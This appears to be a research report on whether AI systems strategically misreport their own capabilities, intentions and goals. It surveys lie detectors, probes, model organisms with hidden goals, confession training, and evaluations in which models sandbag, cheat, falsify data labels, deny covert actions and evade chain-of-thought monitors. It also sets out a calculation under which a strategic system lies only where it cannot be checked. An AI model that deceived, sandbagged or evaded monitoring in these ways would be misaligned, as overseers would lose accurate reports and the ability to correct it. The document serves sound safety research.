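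The most convincing evidence that a person is lying is an action that contradicts their words, but a chat model mostly produces more words. If it gives one account of its goals in one conversation and describes a secret goal in another, it isn't obvious which statement expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, because an agent can edit a file or send a message that contradicts its other statements.

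### Why a false denial might not be a lie

Even if the evaluator has good evidence that the model has a goal beyond its assigned task, the model's denial might be a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have had only a reflex to write harsher summaries of some people. If so, it could deny having a goal beyond summarising without believing that it had one.

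The model might also be playing a part. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, writing in the style of a novel and describing its own rigid posture. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often named an AI researcher.

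Finally, the instructions may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest error. Experimenters often give a model a secret goal in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. If the model then denies having the goal, it could be lying, but it could also be playing a role or obeying an instruction to keep quiet.

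Researchers have tried several ways around these difficulties. Some ignore the model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. Others train a model on invented documents to make it believe a chosen claim. This only sometimes works, and checking whether it has worked requires the same methods as for any other belief. Studying deception in real use provides more actions to examine, but also more possible explanations for each.

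Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody could currently demonstrate this. That matters most when a developer would have to delay a release based on the detector alone, and less when she only uses it to decide where to look next.

### Asking the model afterwards

After the model says C, an evaluator could ask whether it had a hidden goal at the time. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the answer is weak evidence about that earlier moment. He imagines telling a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number and the model says 7.

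Suppose the software picks the most probable word at every step until that last question, and samples at random only for the answer. Every repetition of the game is then identical up to the last question, but the answers may differ. If the model answers 7 in one game and 4 in another, it can't have chosen those numbers before the user asked, and must have picked each one as it answered.

Similarly, a model that confesses "I was secretly trying to protect myself" may be composing a plausible explanation of its earlier words. This argument applies best to a goal that the model supposedly adopted during the conversation. If training built a goal into the model's parameters, the goal existed before anyone asked about it, but the confession alone doesn't prove that there is such a goal.

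Shkolnikov also proposes testing whether a model's false answers depend on their usefulness. If a model is merely inaccurate, it should admit to things it hasn't done as well as deny things it has. If it gives the false answer mainly when that answer protects a gain, the benefit of misleading someone is probably part of the cause. For C, an evaluator could compare how often models with a hidden goal deny having one with how often models without one claim to have one. More false denials than false admissions would be only moderate evidence that the denials depend on their usefulness, because ordinary training to sound harmless also favours denials.

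### What written reasoning can and cannot show

If a model writes "I should hide my real objective" in its chain of thought and then makes a claim about its intentions, the chain of thought is much better evidence that it believes otherwise than the claim itself could be. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as generally unambiguous. They also think the chain of thought is a sound basis for labeling examples from current models, which still struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning.

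The absence of deceptive reasoning in the chain of thought is much weaker evidence of honesty. Taylor and colleagues found that models could underperform on specially built tests without any sign of it in their reasoning. Future models may do more thinking without writing it down, or may write it in a form that people can't read. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have repeatedly put training pressure on the chain of thought by accident, which can make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

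Relying on written reasoning to confirm lies also limits what researchers can learn about other lie detectors. If every confirmed lie in a test set comes with a written intention to lie, a detector may score well just by detecting that written intention. Researchers would not know whether it could catch a model that lies without writing down its intention.

### Models that keep a verified secret

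Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to provide better examples. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw in order to test detection methods. A model organism can test a lie detector only if it believes the opposite of what it says. The team surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held such beliefs. A model that has learned to deny a secret may have learned only to produce the denial, without believing that the secret is true.

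Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms of seven kinds, using two Qwen models that reason before answering. One kind acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information. The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

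The organisms had also learned from examples of written reasoning, so they might have been imitating it too. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave them unfamiliar tasks where the hidden belief would matter. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one Qwen model and 78% with the other. Organisms that underperformed at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems. By comparison, an earlier organism that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

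For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also prompted 31 models to lie or be honest when answering trivia questions, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions. They tried four detectors on both kinds of lie. Two were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The third asked the model 50 unrelated questions and measured the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The fourth was a separate AI model that read the chain of thought and judged whether the answer was a lie.

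The table gives median results for the detectors that did not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing scores 0.50. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
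|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the chain of thought did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly because they used the chain of thought to choose the examples.

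The probe on the answer classified trained lies barely better than guessing, yet its ranking score was 0.75. Its scores therefore contained some information, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary answers. An evaluator with a new model would have the same difficulty, because she would have no confirmed lies from that model to help her adjust the cut-off.

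The failures also had different causes. When Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the gender secret in a prompt, the probe on the answer and the unrelated questions also did badly, so these detectors seem to detect this kind of lie poorly. The probe on "did you lie?" still reached 0.85 in the untrained models, so training probably caused its decline.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal". The results fall far short of the strong hope. Suppose the evaluator thinks C is equally likely to be a lie or sincere. If a detector that is right 82% of the time about both lies and honest answers classifies C as honest, the chance that it is a lie falls to 18%. At 65% accuracy, the chance falls only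 to 35%. To reduce it to 5%, the detector would have to be right 95% of the time on models like the one she is evaluating.

### Proving a belief is already a kind of lie detection

To show that an organism is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. But anyone who can show that has already detected the lie. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. It means researchers can build test sets only from lies that some method can already expose in at least one setting.

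These tests still have some value because researchers can establish the belief from one source, such as the reasoning, and give the detector only another, such as the final answer. A detector that succeeds can identify lies without seeing the evidence used to establish the belief. But the sample leaves out the best-hidden lies. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 models lie and only 60 reveal their belief in their reasoning. A detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40. The researchers can verify only the 60, so they report that it catches 90% of lies, although the true figure is 58%.

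Other sources of evidence for belief also have weaknesses. A model's behaviour in another context may show a belief that it doesn't hold in this one. Methods that read beliefs from a model's internal activity are rarely reliable and general enough. Researchers can also point to the training or instructions they used to instil the belief, but these may produce only the corresponding behaviour. Agreement between several sources would be more convincing, though requiring it would probably restrict the sample to even easier cases.

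### What a detector may learn instead of lying

A lie detector can also score well by picking up something that merely accompanies the lies in its test set. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, studied detectors that work from a numerical summary of a model's text. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging when the honest and sandbagged answers came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model was writing, and could even tell one model's honest answers from another's.

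This result concerns detectors that read text, so it doesn't show that probes of internal activity make the same mistake. It does show that evaluators should ask for a comparison of lies and honest answers from the same model. Lin and colleagues found that checking a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers, so the answers contained detectable signs of sandbagging.

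A detector can also learn to recognize particular kinds of lie rather than lying in general. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including denials of ability, agreement with mistaken users and misleading explanations of an answer. They trained Gemma models to report whether they had lied. On kinds of lie included in the training, the ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking an untrained model.

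Training detectors on one denial of ability helped them detect another, but training on other kinds of lie barely helped them detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned surface features of each setting. This is discouraging for C, because researchers have few confirmed lies to train on in which a model denies having goals.

The labels were uncertain too. When another AI model reviewed the examples with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. For one type of example, in which a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer, so a detector that disagreed with those labels might have been right.

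Untrained models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" or "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked "did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that a third-person question takes it out of the role. The questions also differed in format, since some required a single letter and others an explanation and a score, so the change from "you" to "the AI" may not account for the whole difference.

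Another reason not to expect the same benefit for C is that many of the transcripts contained evidence of the lie that any reader could use, such as an instruction to deceive. If a model says "I have no goal beyond this task" after doing an ordinary task well, a third-person reader sees nothing to contradict it. Only the model could have more information, and it may not.

### Telling a true denial from a false one

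Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with probes on some of the same organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained. They first collected 163,016 transcripts, most of which contain enough information to tell whether the model's statement is false. For example, the model gives a wrong answer and then claims it answered accurately. They then trained larger probes on these transcripts, including one that combines information from many words and many layers of the model.

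They then tested the probes on statements like C, whose truth can't be determined from the text. Eight organisms denied having various hidden goals, and a denial was false only when the organism had that goal. The researchers removed the reasoning, so the probe could use only the model's internal activity. The ranking score was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' two probes.

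Model identity probably does not explain this result, because each organism made both true and false denials. The subjects of those denials differed, so the probe might have reacted to an organism's favourite subject. In another comparison, two organisms each denied having a goal that only one of them had, and the probe separated their denials with a score of 0.995. Together, the two comparisons make a simple confound less plausible, though neither rules out every alternative.

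The circularity remains, however, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept false denials only if a reader of the chain of thought had flagged them as lies, and true denials only if the reader had not. The result shows that probes can find some lies without seeing the reasoning, but not that they can find lies that never appear in the reasoning.

A much simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 0.913. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This might detect a lie even when a model always denies lying, because an admission can still be slightly more probable after a false answer. So an evaluator who can see these probabilities may not need a probe for such organisms, although the probes did better in some other tests.

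The organism that underperformed at maths was the main exception, with a score of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and that the organism doesn't necessarily believe it has this goal when asked about it. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Yet in Cooney and colleagues' checks, this kind of organism had reasoned about its underperformance on almost every unfamiliar maths problem. Both findings could be correct if the belief is active while the model does maths but not while it answers questions about itself.

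Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that shows this context-dependence more clearly. When its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, it steered answers about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free users it behaved normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, about the same rate as for honest answers.

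Arguably, the persona talking to free users believes it has no hidden goal. Its statement C would then be sincere, and true of the goals guiding it at that moment. But the same model would promote Bird Labs in the next conversation. An evaluator who asked about goals only under free-user instructions could get a sincere denial and a clean reading from the probe. She would need to ask in the contexts where a goal might be active, and she may not know which those are.

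### Training models to confess

Developers can infer a model's beliefs from outside or train the model to report them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that a model produces after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses never lowers the reward for its main answer.

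In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences but got the lengths wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it had not complied. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses rather than of violations. For example, if the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

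OpenAI reports that this training works even without labels showing whether the model complied. A judge rewards an account backed by evidence, and the company says this works because a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. This is plausible for the letter, because the judge can count the words, but much less plausible for C, because a model with a hidden goal and a model without one can give the same denial and point to the same transcript of good behavior. If the judge can't tell the denials apart, it rewards them equally. Any honesty about goals would therefore have to carry over from what the model learned about acts that somebody can check.

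Some evidence suggests that honesty can carry over in this way. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as obtaining a user's email address, and told it not to reveal the objective. The original model never admitted to having one. The trained model almost always did, and it claimed a secret objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 only if there are no missed objectives and no false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98.

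Li and colleagues also tested what the model had learned, using difficult questions that it consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained it to give verdicts that matched the truth but contradicted its apparent beliefs, and much of it returned when the verdicts matched those beliefs but not the truth. The training seems to have taught the model to report what it believed, which is what an evaluator would want for C.

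But the secret objective was in the system prompt, where the model could read it, so to confess, the model had to repeat an instruction and disobey the order to keep it secret. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but doubt that it was the main cause. They also warn that the results may not extend to goals a model acquires in training, since a model might pursue such a goal without being able to describe it.

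### From admitted acts to hidden goals

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that extension in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of versions of one Llama model, most with a single habit they had chosen, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra adjustable values, that made these versions describe their own habits. The adapter could help an evaluator because she can add it to a new version of the model whose habits she doesn't know.

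One of the models they tested the adapter on had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model admitted to 2 of its 52 known behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that nobody had directly trained into the model. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the goal behind all of these behaviours.

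Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report one habit at a time, so it may have had no practice in naming a common purpose. The model may also have learned the behaviours without representing the goal that connects them. In that case, the model could say C sincerely, and no amount of honesty training would produce the admission. In the evidence so far, the effects of training on checkable behaviour extend to some other habits and to goals that a model can read in its instructions, but not to a goal the model acquired in training.

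An admission can be useful even if a denial remains weak evidence. If the model names a particular habit, the evaluator can test for it in situations where it should appear. She shouldn't treat the admission as proof, because this training also produces false admissions. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, 33% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did about 16% of the answers from models with other flaws. If the evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer should raise her estimate to about 19%.

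## How much strategic misreporting these statements may hide

The 10% starting estimate in the last example was made up. To replace it with a real figure, we would need to know how often AI systems strategically misreport facts about themselves, which nobody can measure directly. An evaluator can still work out which rates are consistent with her evidence, and how much any more precise estimate depends on her assumptions.

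### Why there is no single rate

To calculate the rate, she would divide the number of strategic misreports by the number of self-reports. She can't count the misreports, because she can't mark most statements like A, B and C true or false, and a false one may be an honest error. Shi and colleagues distinguish strategic from unintended deception by asking which explanation the evidence best supports. They allow that both explanations may be partly right about the same output, so some false statements will be hard to classify even after careful investigation.

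The count also depends on the definition. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen and colleagues count a signal as deceptive if it leaves the listener with a belief that conflicts with the system's own, and the listener's response could benefit the system. By that definition, a model that wrongly thinks it has a secret goal could deceive someone by denying it, even though the denial is true. Strategic misreporting covers only false statements, so it excludes this case as well as true statements that mislead, such as "I haven't solved any of these problems" from a model that failed them on purpose. Only three of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed touch on deception of that sort.

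The rate of misreporting also depends on what researchers choose as the total, which may be every self-report, every test run, or only the questions they put to a model that has already broken a rule. They also test some kinds of statement far more than others, so an average over existing tests would mostly reflect what they chose to test. Shi and colleagues separate claims about capabilities, future commitments and objectives, which correspond roughly to the capabilities, future conduct and intentions covered in this report. In their survey, 42% of the benchmarks concern claims about the outside world, while few test what models say about their own capabilities.

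### Working out a range

From about 1990 the economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, an approach to problems like this. The researcher first works out every value that the data allow without further assumptions, then sees how much each added assumption narrows the range.

As an invented case, suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 self-reports and can check 300 of them. Thirty prove false. For 10 of those 30 she finds evidence of a contrary belief, and we can suppose that the model also made these ten statements for their effect on her, so they are strategic misreports. The other 20 false statements could be misreports or honest errors. The overall rate is

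rate = 0.3 × (rate among the checked) + 0.7 × (rate among the unchecked).

Between 10 and 30 of the 300 checked statements are strategic misreports, a rate of 3.3% to 10%. The rate among the 700 unchecked statements could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate is therefore between 1% and 73%. It is 1% (10/1,000) if none of the unchecked statements and only ten of the checked ones are misreports, and 73% (730/1,000) if all 700 unchecked statements and all 30 false ones are.

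| Assumption about the 700 unchecked statements | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 73% |
| Misreports are at least as common as among the checked | 3.3% | 73% |
| Misreports are no more common than among the checked | 1% | 10% |
| Misreports are between half and twice as common | 2.2% | 17% |
| Misreports are equally common | 3.3% | 10% |

Every row uses the same data, so some ranges are narrower only because their assumptions are stronger. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An evaluator who reports "3.3% to 10%" should therefore defend the assumption that the unchecked statements resemble the checked ones.

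Checking more of the self-reports would narrow the range in the first row, which runs from 1% to 73%. If she managed to check another 300 and found the same proportions, the range would shrink to between 2% and 46%. Collecting more self-reports of the same kind would not help much. With 100,000 statements in the same proportions, the range would still be 1% to 73%, although each figure would have less random error.

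She could instead investigate the 20 unexplained false statements. If all 20 turned out to be honest errors, the highest possible rate would fall only from 73% to 71% in the first row, but from 10% to 3.3% in the last. Evidence about belief is therefore much more useful to someone who already has good reason to think the unchecked statements are similar to the checked ones.

### Whether the unchecked statements resemble the checked ones

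The 300 statements the evaluator checks may not be representative of the other 700. She is limited to statements that can be checked, and she may start with those that look suspicious, which would make misreports more common among the 300 than among the rest. If she could check any statement and chose 300 at random, the two groups should differ only by chance.

A strategic system gives her a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose it gains 1 unit from a successful lie and loses 10 if somebody catches it. If the chance of getting caught is p, lying is worthwhile when

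(1 − p) − 10p > 0,

which means when p is below about 9%. This system would tell the truth about anything in a log and lie about things no log could settle. The evaluator would find almost no misreports among the 300, and might wrongly conclude that the other 700 were honest as well. Chen and colleagues accordingly list gaps in supervision among the conditions that can trigger deception.

Training that penalises only the lies people catch may have much the same effect as this calculation, even if the system never does it. The system still has to distinguish statements people can check from those they can't, but this mostly requires knowledge of people and software, so a model could be good at it even with little self-knowledge.

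Lack of self-knowledge is the main reason to expect fewer strategic misreports among the 700. A model misreports strategically only if it believes something contrary to its statement, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own conduct were almost unrelated to what they did. If a model has no idea how often it would copy itself, the answer "I would not" probably doesn't conceal a contrary belief. False statements could then be more common among the 700 than among the 300, even if strategic misreports are rarer. The flattering shift in models' forecasts about themselves is consistent with either strategic misreporting or a lack of self-knowledge.

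How convincing each argument is depends on the statement. For A, strategic lying is the greatest concern, because a model may have solved a similar exercise minutes earlier and may know that the evaluator can't prove inability. For B, ignorance seems more likely than lying. For C, a model could easily hide a goal that it can read in its instructions, but it may be unable to describe one it acquired in training. A single assumption about all 700 statements is therefore hard to defend, and the evaluator would do better to calculate a separate range for each kind.

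### Looking for sandbagging that nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had searched for spontaneous sandbagging by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. The monitor found no case of a model reasoning in its chain of thought about underperforming on purpose. Other investigators had also found no such reasoning in models released that year. In a few of the institute's transcripts, a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently.

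If the monitor would have caught every case of sandbagging and the transcripts were independent, finding none in 2,700 transcripts would put an upper bound of about 0.11% on the rate. AISI warns that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor can't detect. It had already confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, and it found that monitors sometimes struggle to tell this from honest mistakes. If the evaluator assumes nothing about what the monitor would catch, any failed task in those transcripts could have been failed deliberately.

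Later tests by OpenAI show that a monitor can miss most of a model's sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes an experiment with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When researchers told Astra to sandbag, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong only because of the instruction to sandbag. The monitor caught nearly 100% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

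If AISI's monitor had caught only 11% of cases, the upper bound would rise from 0.11% to about 1%. If it had caught none, the 2,700 transcripts would give no upper bound. Such low detection rates are probably too pessimistic for the 2025 models, which had no instruction to hide anything and may have been worse at hiding things. They are more realistic for a repeat of the search on Astra.

OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. But its researchers instructed Astra to sandbag and to hide it, so the experiment measures an ability and does not estimate how often Astra would do either unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies its findings on evading monitors in the same way. In the WMDP test, Astra hid the sandbagging only when the researchers explicitly asked it to, and not when it was told that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

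### Denials after breaking the rules

Researchers can also question a model after it has done something it shouldn't. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal and put them in situations where secretly breaking the rules would serve it. After OpenAI's o1 had done so, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. This figure covers only questions asked after o1 had acted covertly in a scenario that provoked such behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often o1 lies in general.

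Duan and colleagues also mention that, in the same experiments, some models deliberately did badly on a test without being told to. They did this when they inferred that a good score could lead developers to remove the ability being tested, which would threaten a goal in their system prompt. This behavior is much closer to a false "I cannot", although the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

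In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a form of training meant to reduce covert actions. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from about 13% to 0.4% in these tests. These figures don't measure how often the model would deny its covert actions.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers newer models and misconduct that nobody had prompted. In these tests a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes outside the limits set for the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half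 the time.

The share of missing admissions is again a share of cases in which a model had attempted to cheat. AISI also acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model that thinks an internet search was allowed makes an honest error when it says it did nothing wrong, so this share is not a rate of strategic misreporting.

The same analysis weakens AISI's earlier result on sandbagging. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, so they may also be able to underperform on purpose without mentioning it.

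These denials concern past acts, which can be checked against a log, so in the invented case they would belong with the 300 checked statements. They show that some models give false accounts when they have something to conceal. That makes it more plausible that models would do the same in a statement like A, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Developers' figures from 2026

Apollo Research also tested a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them. If it had done so in all 17 runs, the denial rate would be 100% of the runs in which it falsified labels and 0.17% of all runs.

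Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models. At the earlier rate, it would have produced about 34. The falsification therefore seems to have depended on what Astra was told about the consequences, which fits a deliberate act better than a random error.

OpenAI ran two tests of misleading statements by models about their own work. One used programming tasks chosen to elicit false claims, including claims about capability, such as which tools the models could use. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misrepresentation was four times Astra's. In the other test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't working, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. Because the scenarios in both tests provoked false statements and OpenAI left out the standard instructions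 that discourage them, the rates should be higher than in normal use.

OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for this misbehaviour, but the flags cover every kind, including deleting data and getting around security controls, so the share involving a false self-report must be smaller. Milder flags, which cover behaviour such as overstating success, appeared in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

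Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic found behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Judgements like these suggest whether a problem has grown since the previous model, but nobody could use them to calculate what share of self-reports contain strategic misreporting.

| Evidence | How the behaviour arose | Denominator | Result |
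|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Spontaneous | More than 2,700 test transcripts | No written reasoning about sandbagging |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | Provoked by the scenario | Follow-up questions after o1 had acted covertly | Deception continued in over 85% |
| AISI on cheating | Spontaneous cheating, then a direct question | Cases of attempted cheating | Described as wrong less than half the time |
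| Apollo Research on Astra, 2026 | Provoked by the scenario | 10,000 runs | False labels in 0.17%, some repeated when questioned |
| OpenAI on simulated Codex work | Spontaneous | 54,218 tasks | Serious flags of any kind in 0.063% |
| OpenAI on hidden sandbagging | Instructed | Questions Astra got wrong only when told to sandbag | Monitor caught fewer than 11% |

Averaging these results would be a mistake. They also don't establish a trend in strategic misreporting, although Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of OpenAI's direct comparisons of misleading statements. The test setup can matter more than the model. In *DecepEval*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived far more often with added inducements.

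### How large the hidden share could be

One reason to suspect that these statements hide a lot of strategic misreporting is that a model can easily say "I cannot" when it can. OpenAI is somewhat reassured by evidence that Astra can't hide reasoning that a task forces it to write out, but a false denial of ability may not need any written reasoning. In AISI's tests for the system card, Astra could work without written reasoning on competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes and still solve them, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI notes that the new figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a model that can do this much unwritten mathematics could probably also decide to deny an ability without writing out its reasoning.

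Astra has also become harder to monitor without being told to hide. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When researchers also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. But a false statement about a goal or an ability may not leave incriminating actions for a monitor to find, as an attack does.

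The few self-reports that matter most may also be the most likely to be false. A model has little to gain from misreporting whether it can write a sonnet, but might gain a lot from denying a hacking ability that would delay its release. A low average rate of misreporting could hide a high rate among such denials. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. His worry is informed, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

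Strategic misreporting may account for only a small share of these statements, because it requires a model to believe something contrary to what it says and to aim to mislead. A false "I cannot" can instead come from refusal training or a stock phrase. Models also seem to know too little about their future conduct to have much to hide in statements like B. The most worrying results on hidden sandbagging come from models that were following instructions, and spontaneous serious misbehaviour was rare in the simulated Codex work. AISI also looked for cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted and found none, which counts somewhat against Williams's worry.

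Evaluation awareness weakens this reassurance. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo also tested the model for only three days and does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

Strategic misreports seem more likely to be a small share of self-reports than a large one, because in most cases a model has no secret to protect and little to gain. This is less reassuring when a model denies having a dangerous ability just before release. The model might then have a stronger motive to mislead, a false denial could be very hard to detect, and no published rate comes close to measuring how often such a denial is strategic.

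If models misreport strategically wherever they can get away with it, they should do so more often when they believe nobody can check, whereas this belief should make little difference if most false self-reports come from ignorance or habit. An evaluator could test this with facts that she can secretly check, such as whether a model has already solved a certain kind of exercise. She would give every copy of the model the same reason to deny the ability, but tell half of them that she has a complete record of their work and the other half that no record exists. She would then count the false denials in each half that come with evidence that the copy believed it had the ability.

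The ratio between the two groups' denial rates could replace the guess about the 700 unchecked statements. Suppose copies that think no record exists make such denials three times as often as the other copies. If the same ratio holds between the unchecked and checked statements in the invented case, the overall rate is between 8% and 24%. If the two groups deny the ability equally often, it is between 3.3% and 10%.

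A clear rise would be more informative than no difference, which could occur because all the copies suspect that a record exists. She would also need to repeat the experiment for other kinds of statement, because a ratio measured on denials of ability might not apply to B, where the model may not know the answer, or to C. To test C, she would first need a model whose hidden goal she had already confirmed.

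## How a test for breach could treat self-reports

Courts have long had to judge what people say about their own intentions, usually without any record of what those people were thinking. The courts' rules don't transfer directly to AI systems, but an adjudicator deciding whether a model broke a rule against deception can borrow from them, especially the rules on who has to prove what.

### A state of mind as a fact

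In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, a company's directors had invited the public to lend it money. Their prospectus said the loan would pay for work on the buildings, horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. An investor who lost his money sued them for deceit. The directors replied that they had only stated an intention and were not liable for failing to carry it out.

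The court disagreed. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that what a person intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he accepted that it is very difficult to prove. The judges inferred from the circumstances that the directors had really wanted the money to pay the company's debts. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers, £5,000 to another lender and large sums to tradesmen, and the directors had discussed these difficulties at board meetings. Their answers under cross-examination also counted against them.

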